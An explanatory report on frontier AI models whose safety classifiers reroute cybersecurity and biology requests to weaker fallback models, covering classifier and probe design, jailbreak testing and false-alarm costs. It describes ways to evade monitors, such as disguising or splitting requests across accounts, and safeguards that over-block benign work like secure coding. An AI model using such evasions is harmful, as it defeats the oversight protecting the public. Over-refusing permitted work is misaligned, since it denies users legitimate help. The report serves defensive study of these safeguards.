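# Rerouting risky AI requests to a weaker model, and how well it withstands determined attackers

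## Why some requests to a frontier model are answered by a weaker one

Some of the most capable AI models on public sale do not answer every request themselves. An automated detector checks each request, and if one falls in a restricted area, mainly cybersecurity or biology, a less capable model from the same company answers it instead. OpenAI began doing this in February 2026 with a coding model. Anthropic followed in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, then the strongest model it had put on general sale.

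Suppose a security consultant, hired to test a client's network, asks Fable 5 to write an exploit, which is code that uses a software flaw to break into a system. The reply comes from Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker Anthropic model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page for customers, lists exploits, malware and attack tooling among the topics that trigger the switch. The consultant sees a notice that the model has changed and a label showing which model wrote the answer. Opus has its own safeguards and may also refuse the request. The consultant's request was legitimate, but a criminal could have sent the same words, and the detector has little besides the conversation to tell the two apart.

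### One set of weights, two kinds of user

A language model's abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and a developer cannot easily sell a model that can write software but not attack it. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it said that the payments company Stripe had used the model to carry out a migration across 50 million lines of code in a day, which would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reported that in Anthropic's testing, Mythos, the restricted counterpart of Fable, took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows.

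Many individual requests are also dual use, meaning they can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code". The request could come from a programmer who wants to fix the code or an intruder who wants to attack a system that runs it. In biology, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Similarly, makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against. Questions from either kind of research could look alarming out of context, and Anthropic expects sophisticated attackers to exploit this by making dangerous work look like ordinary research.

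Anthropic responded by offering the same weights under two names. It released Fable 5 to the general public with the detector on, and gave Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. It also planned to give selected biologists a version with the biological safeguards lifted and the cybersecurity ones kept. Giving vetted users a model with some safeguards removed is called trusted access. Anthropic said Fable performed effectively the same as Mythos in the more than 95% of early sessions that involved no switch to the weaker model. The public and restricted products therefore differ in their safeguards, and someone who got past all of Fable's would in effect be using Mythos.

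(The 95% figure counts how often the detector stayed quiet. It is no estimate of how many users are harmless, since plenty of harmless people are among those whose requests it flagged.)

### What a developer can do about it

The simplest choice is to withhold the model. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, the first model of this class, only to cyber defenders and operators of critical software, through Project Glasswing. Withholding a model leaves outside attackers with nothing to attack, but everyone else loses it too, even for work unrelated to hacking or pathogens. Anthropic estimated that holding Fable 5 back until its biology safeguards were much better would have delayed general access by weeks or months. Developers may also have reasons other than misuse to withhold a model. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*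 that whether people keep control of a model depends partly on its developer's readiness to delay it if it shows worrying signs, by choice or under legal duty.

A developer can instead train the main model to refuse risky requests. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex, its coding model of February 2026, to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, and to be as helpful as possible on most dual-use ones. This works fairly well when a request is clearly harmful or clearly harmless, but when it could be either, a strict model turns away defenders and a lenient one helps attackers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, calls training an important layer of protection but describes a separate monitor as well, because context helps so much in telling defensive work from attacks. Refusal training also leaves the dangerous ability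 in the model, so anyone who persuades the model to comply can use that ability in full.

A more radical version of the training approach is to leave the dangerous skill out. Anthropic kept cybersecurity tasks out of the training of Claude Opus 5, a later model, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Exchanges that look like cybersecurity risks still go from Opus 5 to Opus 4.8, so Anthropic evidently did not think the omission was enough. General programming skill presumably carries over to cybersecurity.

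The third choice is to block the request. The developer runs a safety classifier, a smaller automated system that reads requests and outputs and flags those in a restricted area. When it flags one, the main model's answer stops. The developer can retrain the classifier without retraining the main model, as Anthropic did for biology over several weeks in the summer of 2026. The drawback is that harmless users whose requests are flagged get no answer. Anthropic still blocks some requests outright. At launch it rerouted requests that looked like attempts to copy Fable's abilities into a competing model; by December 2026 it was blocking attempts to extract the model's reasoning, with no second model to answer them. Programmers who use Fable through Anthropic's programming interface also get no answer to a flagged request unless they have set up an alternative.

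Rerouting keeps the classifier and adds an answer from the less capable model, which this report calls the fallback model. Anthropic argued that a reply from Opus 4.8 is "a far better experience than an outright refusal from Fable". That is true for the consultant with an ordinary question. It also means the developer can make the classifier more sensitive, if users whose questions are wrongly flagged lose only some quality in the answer. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions restricted, which would have been much harder to defend if each flagged question had gone unanswered.

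But the attacker also gets an answer, from a model that Anthropic describes as highly capable, so rerouting is only as safe as the fallback model. It also makes it harder for customers to tell what they are buying. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reports that testers who ran Fable 5 through Anthropic's coding tool had to search separate log entries to see which answers had come from Opus 4.8. When Anthropic released version 5.1 in September, it published scores for Fable and Mythos side by side. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) pointed to a 5.1-point gap on the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench, which the cybersecurity safeguards had caused on tasks that did not involve cybersecurity.

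### Errors, jailbreaks and uplift

A classifier can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless request that it flags, as when someone asks Fable 5 to explain blood test results and the biology classifier sends the question to a weaker model. A false negative is a harmful request that it misses, such as a request for help building ransomware that reaches Fable 5. A developer can make the classifier more sensitive to reduce false negatives, but this increases false positives. Anthropic chose to accept many false positives at launch, and Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, told Fortune (2026) that some benign requests might "end up being blocked initially".

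A jailbreak is a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Some companies and officials say "bypass", and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) treats the two words as synonyms. An attacker who rewords a forbidden request until the classifier no longer recognises it, and then gets a working answer, has found a jailbreak. A plain false negative needs no trick, since the classifier may simply have a gap in what it covers. OpenAI tested GPT-5.3-Codex for the two separately. One group of testers looked for techniques that defeat the monitor, and another looked for harmful content that the monitor mislabels.

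A task-specific jailbreak unlocks one restricted task and does not carry over to others. For example, a wording might get the model to explain how to hide from one brand of antivirus software but fail when the attacker moves on to stealing passwords. Anthropic calls such jailbreaks "narrow" or "non-universal". A universal jailbreak is one technique that unlocks most or all of a restricted class. The difference matters because an attack on a real network takes many different steps, and someone with a task-specific jailbreak would need a new one for each step the classifier covers. In its tests, OpenAI gave testers six forbidden requests and counted a technique as universal if it consistently produced forbidden content on all six, or as partly universal if it did so on at least four. Six requests are a small sample of what an attacker might want.

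Uplift is what an attacker can do with the model beyond what other available tools already allow. It depends on the date as much as on the model. In a proposal for grading jailbreaks, Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that could have found Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, would have given its user a serious advantage. Finding it today gives no advantage, because every vulnerability scanner detects it. Much of the argument over Fable 5 depends on this comparison with other available tools. If a bypass yields something any free model would have supplied, the classifier has still failed, but the attacker gets no uplift.

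### From GPT-5.3-Codex to Fable 5.2

GPT-5.3-Codex, released on February 5, 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the internal rules that tie a model's risk level to the safeguards it must have. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyberattacks, by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this but could not rule it out, so it sent some high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, a less capable model. For the same reason, it held back the full programming access that would have let customers automate the model at scale, as Goldman (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*.

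According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page for developers, the safety checks initially applied to whole accounts, so an affected user had to join the trusted access programme to get GPT-5.3-Codex back. OpenAI planned to move to checks on individual requests in most cases.

Anthropic's launch came four months later, on June 9, less than three months after it had judged the Mythos class too dangerous for the public under any existing safeguards. Three days after the launch, a US government order led Anthropic to suspend both models. Fable 5 returned on July 1, and version 5.1 followed on September 1. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026), dated November 9, announced the current pair, which again share one underlying model. Organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can now apply for access to Mythos through verification programmes.

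By then, rerouting had spread to models below Fable. The table shows the fallback model for each kind of flagged request as of December 2026, based on the Fable help page and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. The last column covers a narrow set of tasks in building large language models, such as low-level programming for certain AI chips.

| Model the user chose | Offensive cybersecurity | Dual-use biology | Language-model development |
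|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No rerouting | No rerouting |

Anthropic lets Opus 5 answer the biology questions that Fable is not allowed to answer, but does not let Opus 5 answer the riskier hacking questions. "Weaker" here means weaker in the field that the request concerns.

### Who counts as a determined attacker

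Here, a determined attacker is someone with time, skill, money and many attempts, whereas most people who test a safeguard give up after trying a few wordings. Anthropic expects determined attackers in cybersecurity, where criminals can profit from attacks and so have a reason to invest in getting past the classifier. In biology, it worries about well-resourced groups, and cites a 2026 assessment by the US intelligence agencies that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

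OpenAI reported anecdotally that its more skilled teams of testers found universal jailbreaks in less time, while less skilled teams spent longer and reported none. Persistence may matter as much as skill. If a technique works once in a hundred tries, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 87% for 200 tries. A safeguard that stops 99% of attempts can therefore fail against one patient person. This calculation overstates the attacker's chances in one respect, because it assumes that nobody is monitoring the attempts. OpenAI keeps a running record of suspicious activity on each account, and an attacker whose account is closed after 20 failures can't make 200 tries without regaining access.

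Neither company promises that such a person will always fail. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that probably no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. Anthropic instead aimed to keep task-specific jailbreaks narrow and make universal ones very expensive to produce, with monitoring to catch those that succeed. Judging the arrangement by that aim means asking how expensive a bypass is and how much more it gives the attacker than the fallback model would have provided without one.

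## How the detector decides that a request is risky

Suppose the security consultant uploads a report on a client's network and asks Fable 5.2 for code that proves one of the listed weaknesses is real. Before Fable answers, automated checks run on both the typed request and the uploaded report. According to Anthropic's help page for Fable, the checks also cover stored memory, web search results and material from connectors, which link Claude to other services. A user can therefore set off the detector with text someone else wrote, such as attack code quoted in the client's report.

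The checks continue while Fable writes its answer. A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. In the design Anthropic has published, a classifier rescores the exchange as new tokens arrive, estimating from the text so far how likely the whole exchange is to be harmful. If the score rises above a preset threshold, the exchange is flagged and the answer stops. In the consultant's case, the opening lines might explain the weakness in general terms and score low, and the score might pass the threshold only when working attack code starts to appear.

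The detector thus turns text into a number, and its quality depends on how Anthropic trained it to do that.

### From written rules to a trained classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the method that Anthropic's later detectors build on. It starts with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what the classifier should flag and what it should allow. For chemical weapons, the harmful topics include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the harmless ones include high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals. The constitution lists harmless topics to limit false positives, since a classifier trained only on forbidden chemistry would tend to flag anything that sounds like chemistry.

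The team then used a language model without safety training to write requests on each topic, along with harmful and harmless answers. They made more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and rewriting them as known types of jailbreak. They also had a model invent new attacks, and added harmless text collected from contractors. A company using this method can cover a new danger by rewriting the rules and generating new examples, without waiting for real attacks.

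The classifier is a language model retrained only to label text. Sharma and colleagues used one classifier for requests and another for answers. The answer classifier had the harder task, because it had to predict from an unfinished answer whether the finished one would be harmful. The team penalised it at every token where its prediction differed from the label of the complete answer. During training, they gradually gave more weight to the highest score reached so far, because in real use a single high score stops the answer.

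The team tested the classifiers on 5,681 jailbreak attempts built from techniques kept out of the training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 86% of the attempts when relying on its own refusals, and to less than 5% with the classifiers in place. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

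The same paper reports a much tougher test in which people attacked an earlier prototype. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for prizes of up to $15,000. None submitted a technique that got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would have made it useless as a product. The strong result against human attackers and the low refusal rate therefore come from different systems. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary published a year later, mentions that a bug bounty on the first generation found one universal jailbreak.

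Across all submissions, the most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. Sharma and colleagues used this 60% success rate in a simple model of a weapons project with many steps. If a project has ten steps, each with a 60% chance of a detailed answer, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. They offer this only as an illustration, and it favours the defence because it treats the steps as independent, when a technique that works on one step may well work on the next.

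One apparent universal jailbreak resulted from an error in how engineers had connected the system. The classifier correctly flagged answers, but participants kept receiving up to 128 more tokens after the flag.

### A cheap check first, then an expensive one

By January 2026, Anthropic had found that attackers could exploit the practice of judging requests and answers separately. They could scatter a harmful request among harmless-looking material, or get the model to answer in terms that made no sense without the request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. It was harder to beat but took 50% more compute to run.

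Cunningham and colleagues reduce the computation needed by checking in two stages. A small classifier scores every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones to a larger, more accurate classifier. A flag at the first stage leads to a second check, not a refusal, so the team could set the first classifier to flag freely. In their tests, it passed on about 10% of traffic. Anthropic trained this first stage to pick out likely jailbreaks. OpenAI also checks some traffic in two stages, but Cunningham and colleagues note that its first stage detects the topic, such as whether a text concerns biology.

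Replacing the small classifier with a probe reduced computation further. A probe is a simple detector that uses the main model's internal activity instead of its text. As the model processes each token, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, which it would normally discard. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, then adds the results and a constant to get a raw score, *z* = *w·a* + *b*, where *a* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights and *b* the constant. The estimated probability of harm is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), so a raw score of zero means a 50% probability, and a negative score means the text is probably harmless.

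A probe needs very little computing because it uses values the main model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier the size of the smaller Gemma 3 4B would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

Any detector that works on unfinished text faces a training problem, because the labels apply to whole conversations. If two conversations begin with the same innocent question and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening towards 50%, even though the opening is harmless. Cunningham and colleagues dealt with this by weighting each position in the text in proportion to eᶻ, where z is the probe's raw score at that position. A position with a raw score of 2 then counts about 400 times as much as one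 with a score of −4. The probe therefore receives almost no penalty for rating an innocent opening as innocent, but a heavy one for a confident alarm in a harmless conversation. The team also averaged the scores over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd word would not set off the alarm.

The probe missed around 1.4% of attacks in about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not in the training data. It missed fewer attacks than the small classifier and slightly more than the larger one, but it flagged harmless science questions more often. The red-teamers were not trying to beat this probe, so the result is weaker evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who knows it is there.

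The probe and the larger classifier also tended to make different mistakes, which is why the final system uses both. The probe scores every exchange. When its score is high enough, the larger classifier scores the exchange too, and the system combines them as 0.55 × the probe's raw score + 0.45 × the classifier's. For example, if the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the combined score is −0.25, or a 44% estimated chance of harm. The classifier's score has lowered the estimate, and the threshold determines whether the exchange is still flagged.

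The table compares the four designs in the paper. Cunningham and colleagues called a jailbreak high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
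| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is large and plausible. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add roughly 1% to the computing used for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, which makes it practical to check every request.

The evidence on robustness is weaker than the precise figures suggest. Red-teamers found 13 high-risk jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts on the older design, and one in 198,000 attempts on the final system. If the final system were as weak as the older one, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. This calculation treats attempts as independent, which they are not. The team also changed the test questions and the payments to red-teamers partway through the series. In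 an estimated 1,736 hours, nobody found a universal jailbreak that got the final system to answer all eight questions, which is good evidence that it withstands ordinary attackers. But expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks in the version with two classifiers in stages, using automated tools and substantial effort. Participants in the programme had found none that matched an unprotected model on every question.

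Most of the fall in refusals must have come from something other than the new design, perhaps from different thresholds and training data. Anthropic described the final rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the 0.38% reported in 2025. But when Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the older design, it refused only 0.073% of real queries. The two intermediate designs refused slightly less than the final one.

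### How much of this applies to Fable

Fable 5's cybersecurity detector has the same two stages. As Anthropic explains in the model's system card, a probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a separate language model, and the decision depends on both results.

Anthropic describes the training data for cybersecurity slightly differently. It began with a collection of harmful exchanges and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most. It then added attacks from its own automated red-teaming systems over several rounds. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model uses tools over many steps, because it believes widespread abuse depends on them. The weapons classifiers in the two papers, by contrast, mainly handled questions and answers.

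For the biology classifier it retrained in the summer, Anthropic described a process closer to the one in the papers. It rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and generated new training data from the revised rules. It then checked that the new version still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research.

The system card leaves out the threshold, the weights given to the two scores and the size of the classifier. A company has an obvious reason to keep such details from attackers, but without them outsiders can't work out Fable's error rates from the design. The papers' figures can't be used instead, because the 0.05% refusal rate comes from a classifier for weapons questions on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Fable's detectors cover much broader fields.

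The card reports one test of how well the detector recognises undisguised attack work. In ExploitBench, a model tries to build exploits for 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Fable's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns. Because the attacks were undisguised, the result gives an idea of the detector's coverage but not of its resistance to jailbreaks. In a long task, Fable may also do a fair amount of work before the score passes the threshold, and whether that work is useful to an attacker depends on how far Fable got.

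### Four classes of cybersecurity request

After Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic published the boundaries it wants the cybersecurity classifiers to learn. It sorts requests into four classes by how much they help attackers compared with defenders.

| Class | General example | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Making ransomware | Flag every request |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by breaking into it | Flag until Anthropic can limit access to users it knows to be legitimate |
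| Low-risk dual use | Listing systems that are publicly reachable online | Allow many requests, but flag a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Fixing a flaw that someone has already identified | Allow; any flag is a false positive |

Some requests in the prohibited class come from honest users. Defenders regularly practise evading security software, for example, but Anthropic prohibits help with it because attackers gain far more from it and often use it in real attacks. These classifiers don't cover fraud without malware, game cheating or theft from cryptocurrency wallets, though other classifiers cover some of what they leave out.

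The consultant's request for exploit code is classed as high-risk. Searching for vulnerabilities is also high-risk if other widely available models would miss them, but low-risk if those models could find them. A classifier has to learn this distinction from examples, yet the correct label, like uplift, changes as other tools improve. The same request to search a program for flaws could therefore move from high-risk to low-risk.

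Anthropic has since changed part of this boundary. Starting with Fable 5.1, it allows all users to look for vulnerabilities in source code. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that version 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests than its predecessor in early tests, with safeguards that Anthropic describes as equally strong.

### Why the text often does not settle it

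A penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a system, differs from a crime in who does the work and whether the system's owner agreed to it. A consultant could mention a signed contract, but a classifier that accepted such claims would be easy to fool, and one that ignored them would treat every consultant's request as risky. Fable 5's classifiers lean towards ignoring such claims, which is why Anthropic expects to flag even ordinary professional security work.

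Requests in different classes can also be worded very similarly. On Anthropic's list, taking malware apart to understand it is benign, because defenders do it to protect their systems, but debugging malware is prohibited. Both conversations would contain malicious code and questions about why it behaves as it does, and a user could move from one to the other in a single message. In cases like this, the answer often shows the class more clearly than the request does, since an explanation of how the code hides itself reads differently from a corrected version that hides better.

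Long tasks are also hard to judge, because each step may look harmless until enough of them have accumulated. A classifier that reads the whole exchange is more likely to notice the risk than one that reads each message alone, but an attacker can spread a project over several accounts so that each conversation contains only part of it. Anthropic is looking beyond the text of conversations on its other models. Its help page for Opus 5 and 5.5 mentions adding "a range of account trust signals" to the safeguards.

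### Why the detector can hold when refusal fails

The main model is trained to be helpful, and many jailbreaks exploit this by supplying a reason to comply, such as a fictional setting. The classifier only labels the exchange and doesn't carry out the instructions in it. If the main model does comply, the harmful material usually appears in its answer, where the classifier can detect it even if it missed the risk in the request.

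Sharma and colleagues compared refusal training with classifiers on a random tenth of the prompts from their human red-teaming. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them. This figure was low, probably because many participants had reworded their questions so much that the answers were no longer harmful. Training the model to refuse reduced it only to about 14%. Adding the request classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding the answer classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%.

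An attacker can get past both safeguards only if the main model understands a disguised request and writes a useful answer, while the classifier recognises neither. Cunningham and colleagues measured how two such attacks affected Claude Opus 4's performance on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. The model answered 74.2% correctly without any disguise, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. An attacker who gets past the safeguards might therefore receive noticeably worse answers. But the difference between the two attacks also suggests that some disguises weaken the model less than others, and the researchers expect attackers to find ones that preserve more of its ability.

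A probe also makes disguise harder. If the main model can decode a disguised request well enough to answer it, its activations should contain some trace of the real meaning, however innocent the words look. Anthropic argues that attackers find it much harder to manipulate these internal states than the final text. This is plausible, and it fits the finding that probes and text classifiers make different mistakes. But that finding doesn't show how well a probe would withstand someone who had spent weeks attacking it.

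The text classifier and the probe are not fully independent safeguards. In the final system of the 2026 paper, the classifier was a retrained Claude Haiku 4.5, the probe read the activations of the Claude model it was guarding, and both were trained on similar examples. If one safeguard misses 10% of attacks and another misses 5%, together they miss 0.5% only if their mistakes are unrelated. If every attack that gets past the better safeguard also gets past the weaker one, together they miss 5%, the same as the better safeguard alone.

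## Where the alarm threshold is set and what false alarms cost

A company must decide how high a detector's score has to be to stop an answer. Most harmless conversations score low and most harmful ones score high, but some of each land in the middle. Lowering the threshold therefore catches more attackers but also flags more harmless users. To reduce one error without adding to the other, the company needs a classifier whose scores separate the two groups more cleanly.

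Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to flag a band of requests that it believes are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. A request therefore has to look very clearly safe to reach Fable. In cybersecurity, the margin includes many low-risk dual-use requests and some entirely benign ones. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It expected this to frustrate users, but accepted that in order to make the model's other abilities widely available.

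### Why nearly every flag is a false alarm

Attackers are rare, so even a very good detector mostly flags harmless sessions. In an invented example, Fable handles 1,000,000 sessions, of which 100 are malicious. The detector catches 99% of the malicious sessions and flags 4% of the rest, so it flags 99 malicious sessions and 39,996 harmless ones. Only about 0.25% of the flagged sessions are malicious, which is roughly 400 false alarms for each malicious one caught.

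The table adds two higher thresholds to the same example. All the figures are invented.

| Threshold | Malicious sessions caught, of 100 | Harmless sessions flagged | Malicious share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | 2,000 (0.2%) | 3.8% |
| Medium | 95 | 9,999 (1%) | 0.94% |
| Low | 99 | 39,996 (4%) | 0.25% |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium catches 15 more attackers and adds about 530 false alarms for each additional attacker caught. Lowering it from medium to low catches only four more and adds about 7,500 false alarms for each. Whether catching those four is worth it depends on how much damage they could do and how much a false alarm harms the user.

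Suppose a session has probability *p* of being malicious, missing an attacker does harm *L*, and a false alarm does harm *c*. Flagging the session is worthwhile when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *c*/(*c* + *L*). If a miss is 10,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, the company should flag any session with more than about a 0.01% chance of being malicious. If it then makes false alarms a tenth as harmful, it can lower that threshold roughly tenfold.

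The *p* in this formula is the probability in real traffic, which can be far lower than the classifier's score. If half of a classifier's training examples were harmful, a score of 90% would correspond to a probability of about 0.09% in traffic where one session in 10,000 is malicious. The formula also assumes that a flag prevents all the harm, which overstates the benefit of flagging if the fallback model gives the attacker some help.

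With this many false alarms, a company can't ban users because of a flag alone. It needs other evidence, such as a review of what the user was trying to do. If each session in the example belonged to a different user, banning everyone flagged at the low threshold would remove 99 attackers and nearly 40,000 innocent customers. Waiting for repeated flags helps less than one might expect, because the same harmless users tend to be flagged repeatedly. A virologist who asks about viruses every day for work could collect 20 flags in a month.

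Fallback harms an innocent user far less than a ban, so a company that uses it can set a low threshold. Mistakes did more harm in OpenAI's first version of rerouting because its checks applied to whole accounts. OpenAI acknowledged that it might flag legitimate security work, or even unrelated activity, but expected to affect only "a very small portion of traffic". It gave wrongly rerouted users a feedback command to report the error. The remedy was to join the trusted access programme, but OpenAI recognised that this wouldn't suit everyone, so it planned to check individual requests instead. It gave no false-positive rate, and even a very small portion of a popular product's traffic can include many people.

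### What the launch figure measured

Anthropic's launch figure, a fallback in less than 5% of sessions, includes justified fallbacks, so it is only an upper limit on false positives, as The Hacker News (2026) pointed out.

The gap between the true rate and the ceiling depends on what counts as a mistake. If any flag on an honest user is a mistake, the invented example suggests that nearly all flags are mistakes. By Anthropic's narrower standard, a classifier is working as designed when it stops an honest consultant who asks for exploit code.

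The figure also counts sessions, and a session can contain many requests, so a rate just under 5% could mean that the classifiers flagged only about one request in 400. For example, if a typical session had 20 requests, each with an independent 0.25% chance of setting off the detector, about 4.9% of sessions would include a fallback.

An average over all users doesn't show how much more often some users are flagged than others. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an anonymous test from June 2026, gives some idea of this. It used 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects. Fable's safeguards blocked 43 of them, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

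| Subject | Questions blocked, of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy, econometrics | 0 in each |

One of the blocked biology questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The overall block rate of 36% is a poor guide to ordinary use, because the testers chose several subjects close to the restricted areas. With only 15 questions per subject, the gap between high-school biology and virology could also be due to chance. But 15 blocks out of 15 would be very unlikely unless the classifier was blocking most questions of that kind, which fits the near-total restriction on biology at launch.

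Professional testers saw the same unevenness. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate the model because of refusals and fallbacks. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%.

### Who complained, and what the companies answered

Security professionals complained almost at once. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* quoted Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive research at IBM's X-Force security team, who wrote that Fable "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, a security veteran, told TechCrunch that asking for secure code was enough to trigger the safeguards.

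These two complaints are stronger than a penetration tester's would be, because they concern work that Anthropic says it wants to allow. It lists secure coding and general cybersecurity news as benign, so those flags were errors by its own rules. The anonymous test found no blocks on computer security, but that is consistent with the complaints because it used exam questions. Palmiotti and Suiche were describing practical tasks, and Anthropic had weighted the classifier's training towards long tasks with tools.

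In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the model's safety document, Zvi Mowshowitz called the range of biology questions that sent users to Opus 4.8 sometimes comically broad. He still considered Fable clearly the best model available.

Fortune (2026) reported that some AI researchers objected on principle to Fable's limits on AI development work. One critic argued that concentrating such capabilities slows scientific progress and harms humanity on balance. A more accurate classifier wouldn't resolve this objection, because it is to the restriction itself. People working in other fields could easily miss the issue. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and innovation at Wharton, wrote about how far Fable outperformed other public models and did not dwell on the restrictions.

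False alarms can also damage a model's reputation among people who don't know about them. paddo recalls that when Fable 5 returned in July after its suspension, users insisted it had become "dumber". An outside benchmarking firm then showed that the weights were unchanged and that the classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

At launch, Anthropic called the safeguards "stricter than would be ideal" and promised to narrow them. It asks users to report wrongly blocked requests and keeps Fable traffic for 30 days partly to find false positives. Professionals whose work falls in a restricted area can apply for trusted access.

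### How a wide margin blunts minor jailbreaks

The margin does more than catch borderline requests. It also means that an attacker who fools the classifier slightly may gain nothing of value.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a plain request for working attack code scores 90%, and that some trick lowers every score by 30 percentage points. If the threshold is 70%, the trick succeeds, because the request now scores 60%. If the threshold is 30%, the classifier still flags the request. The trick then works only on requests that would otherwise have scored between 30% and 60%, many of which are harmless and were blocked only as a precaution.

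Anthropic put all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June in this minor category, including the one found by Amazon researchers. After that one, Anthropic retrained the classifier and accepted more false alarms in routine coding. A margin makes sense against tricks with a small effect, but gives little protection against one that makes almost any request look innocent. It also depends on Anthropic having judged correctly which requests are harmless. Anthropic both sets the margin and decides whether a jailbreak stayed inside it, so an outsider would want to see what the model produced before accepting the label "minor".

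A wide margin therefore partly makes up for an inaccurate classifier. If Anthropic narrows the margin without improving the classifier, users get fewer false alarms, but attackers can reach more dangerous material with small tricks.

### The biology update of August 2026

On August 7, Anthropic announced that its new biology classifier, retrained on the rewritten rules, had reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic said it had moved the boundary to let more harmless requests through, and that the classifier had also become better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones. It did not say how much of the reduction came from each change, which matters because moving the boundary alone would normally let more harmful requests through as well.

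People with everyday questions benefited most. Fable can now interpret lab results, explain symptoms and teach biology with far fewer interruptions, and it can give healthcare professionals more help with clinical work. Research biologists gained much less, because requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5. Anthropic says Fable isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

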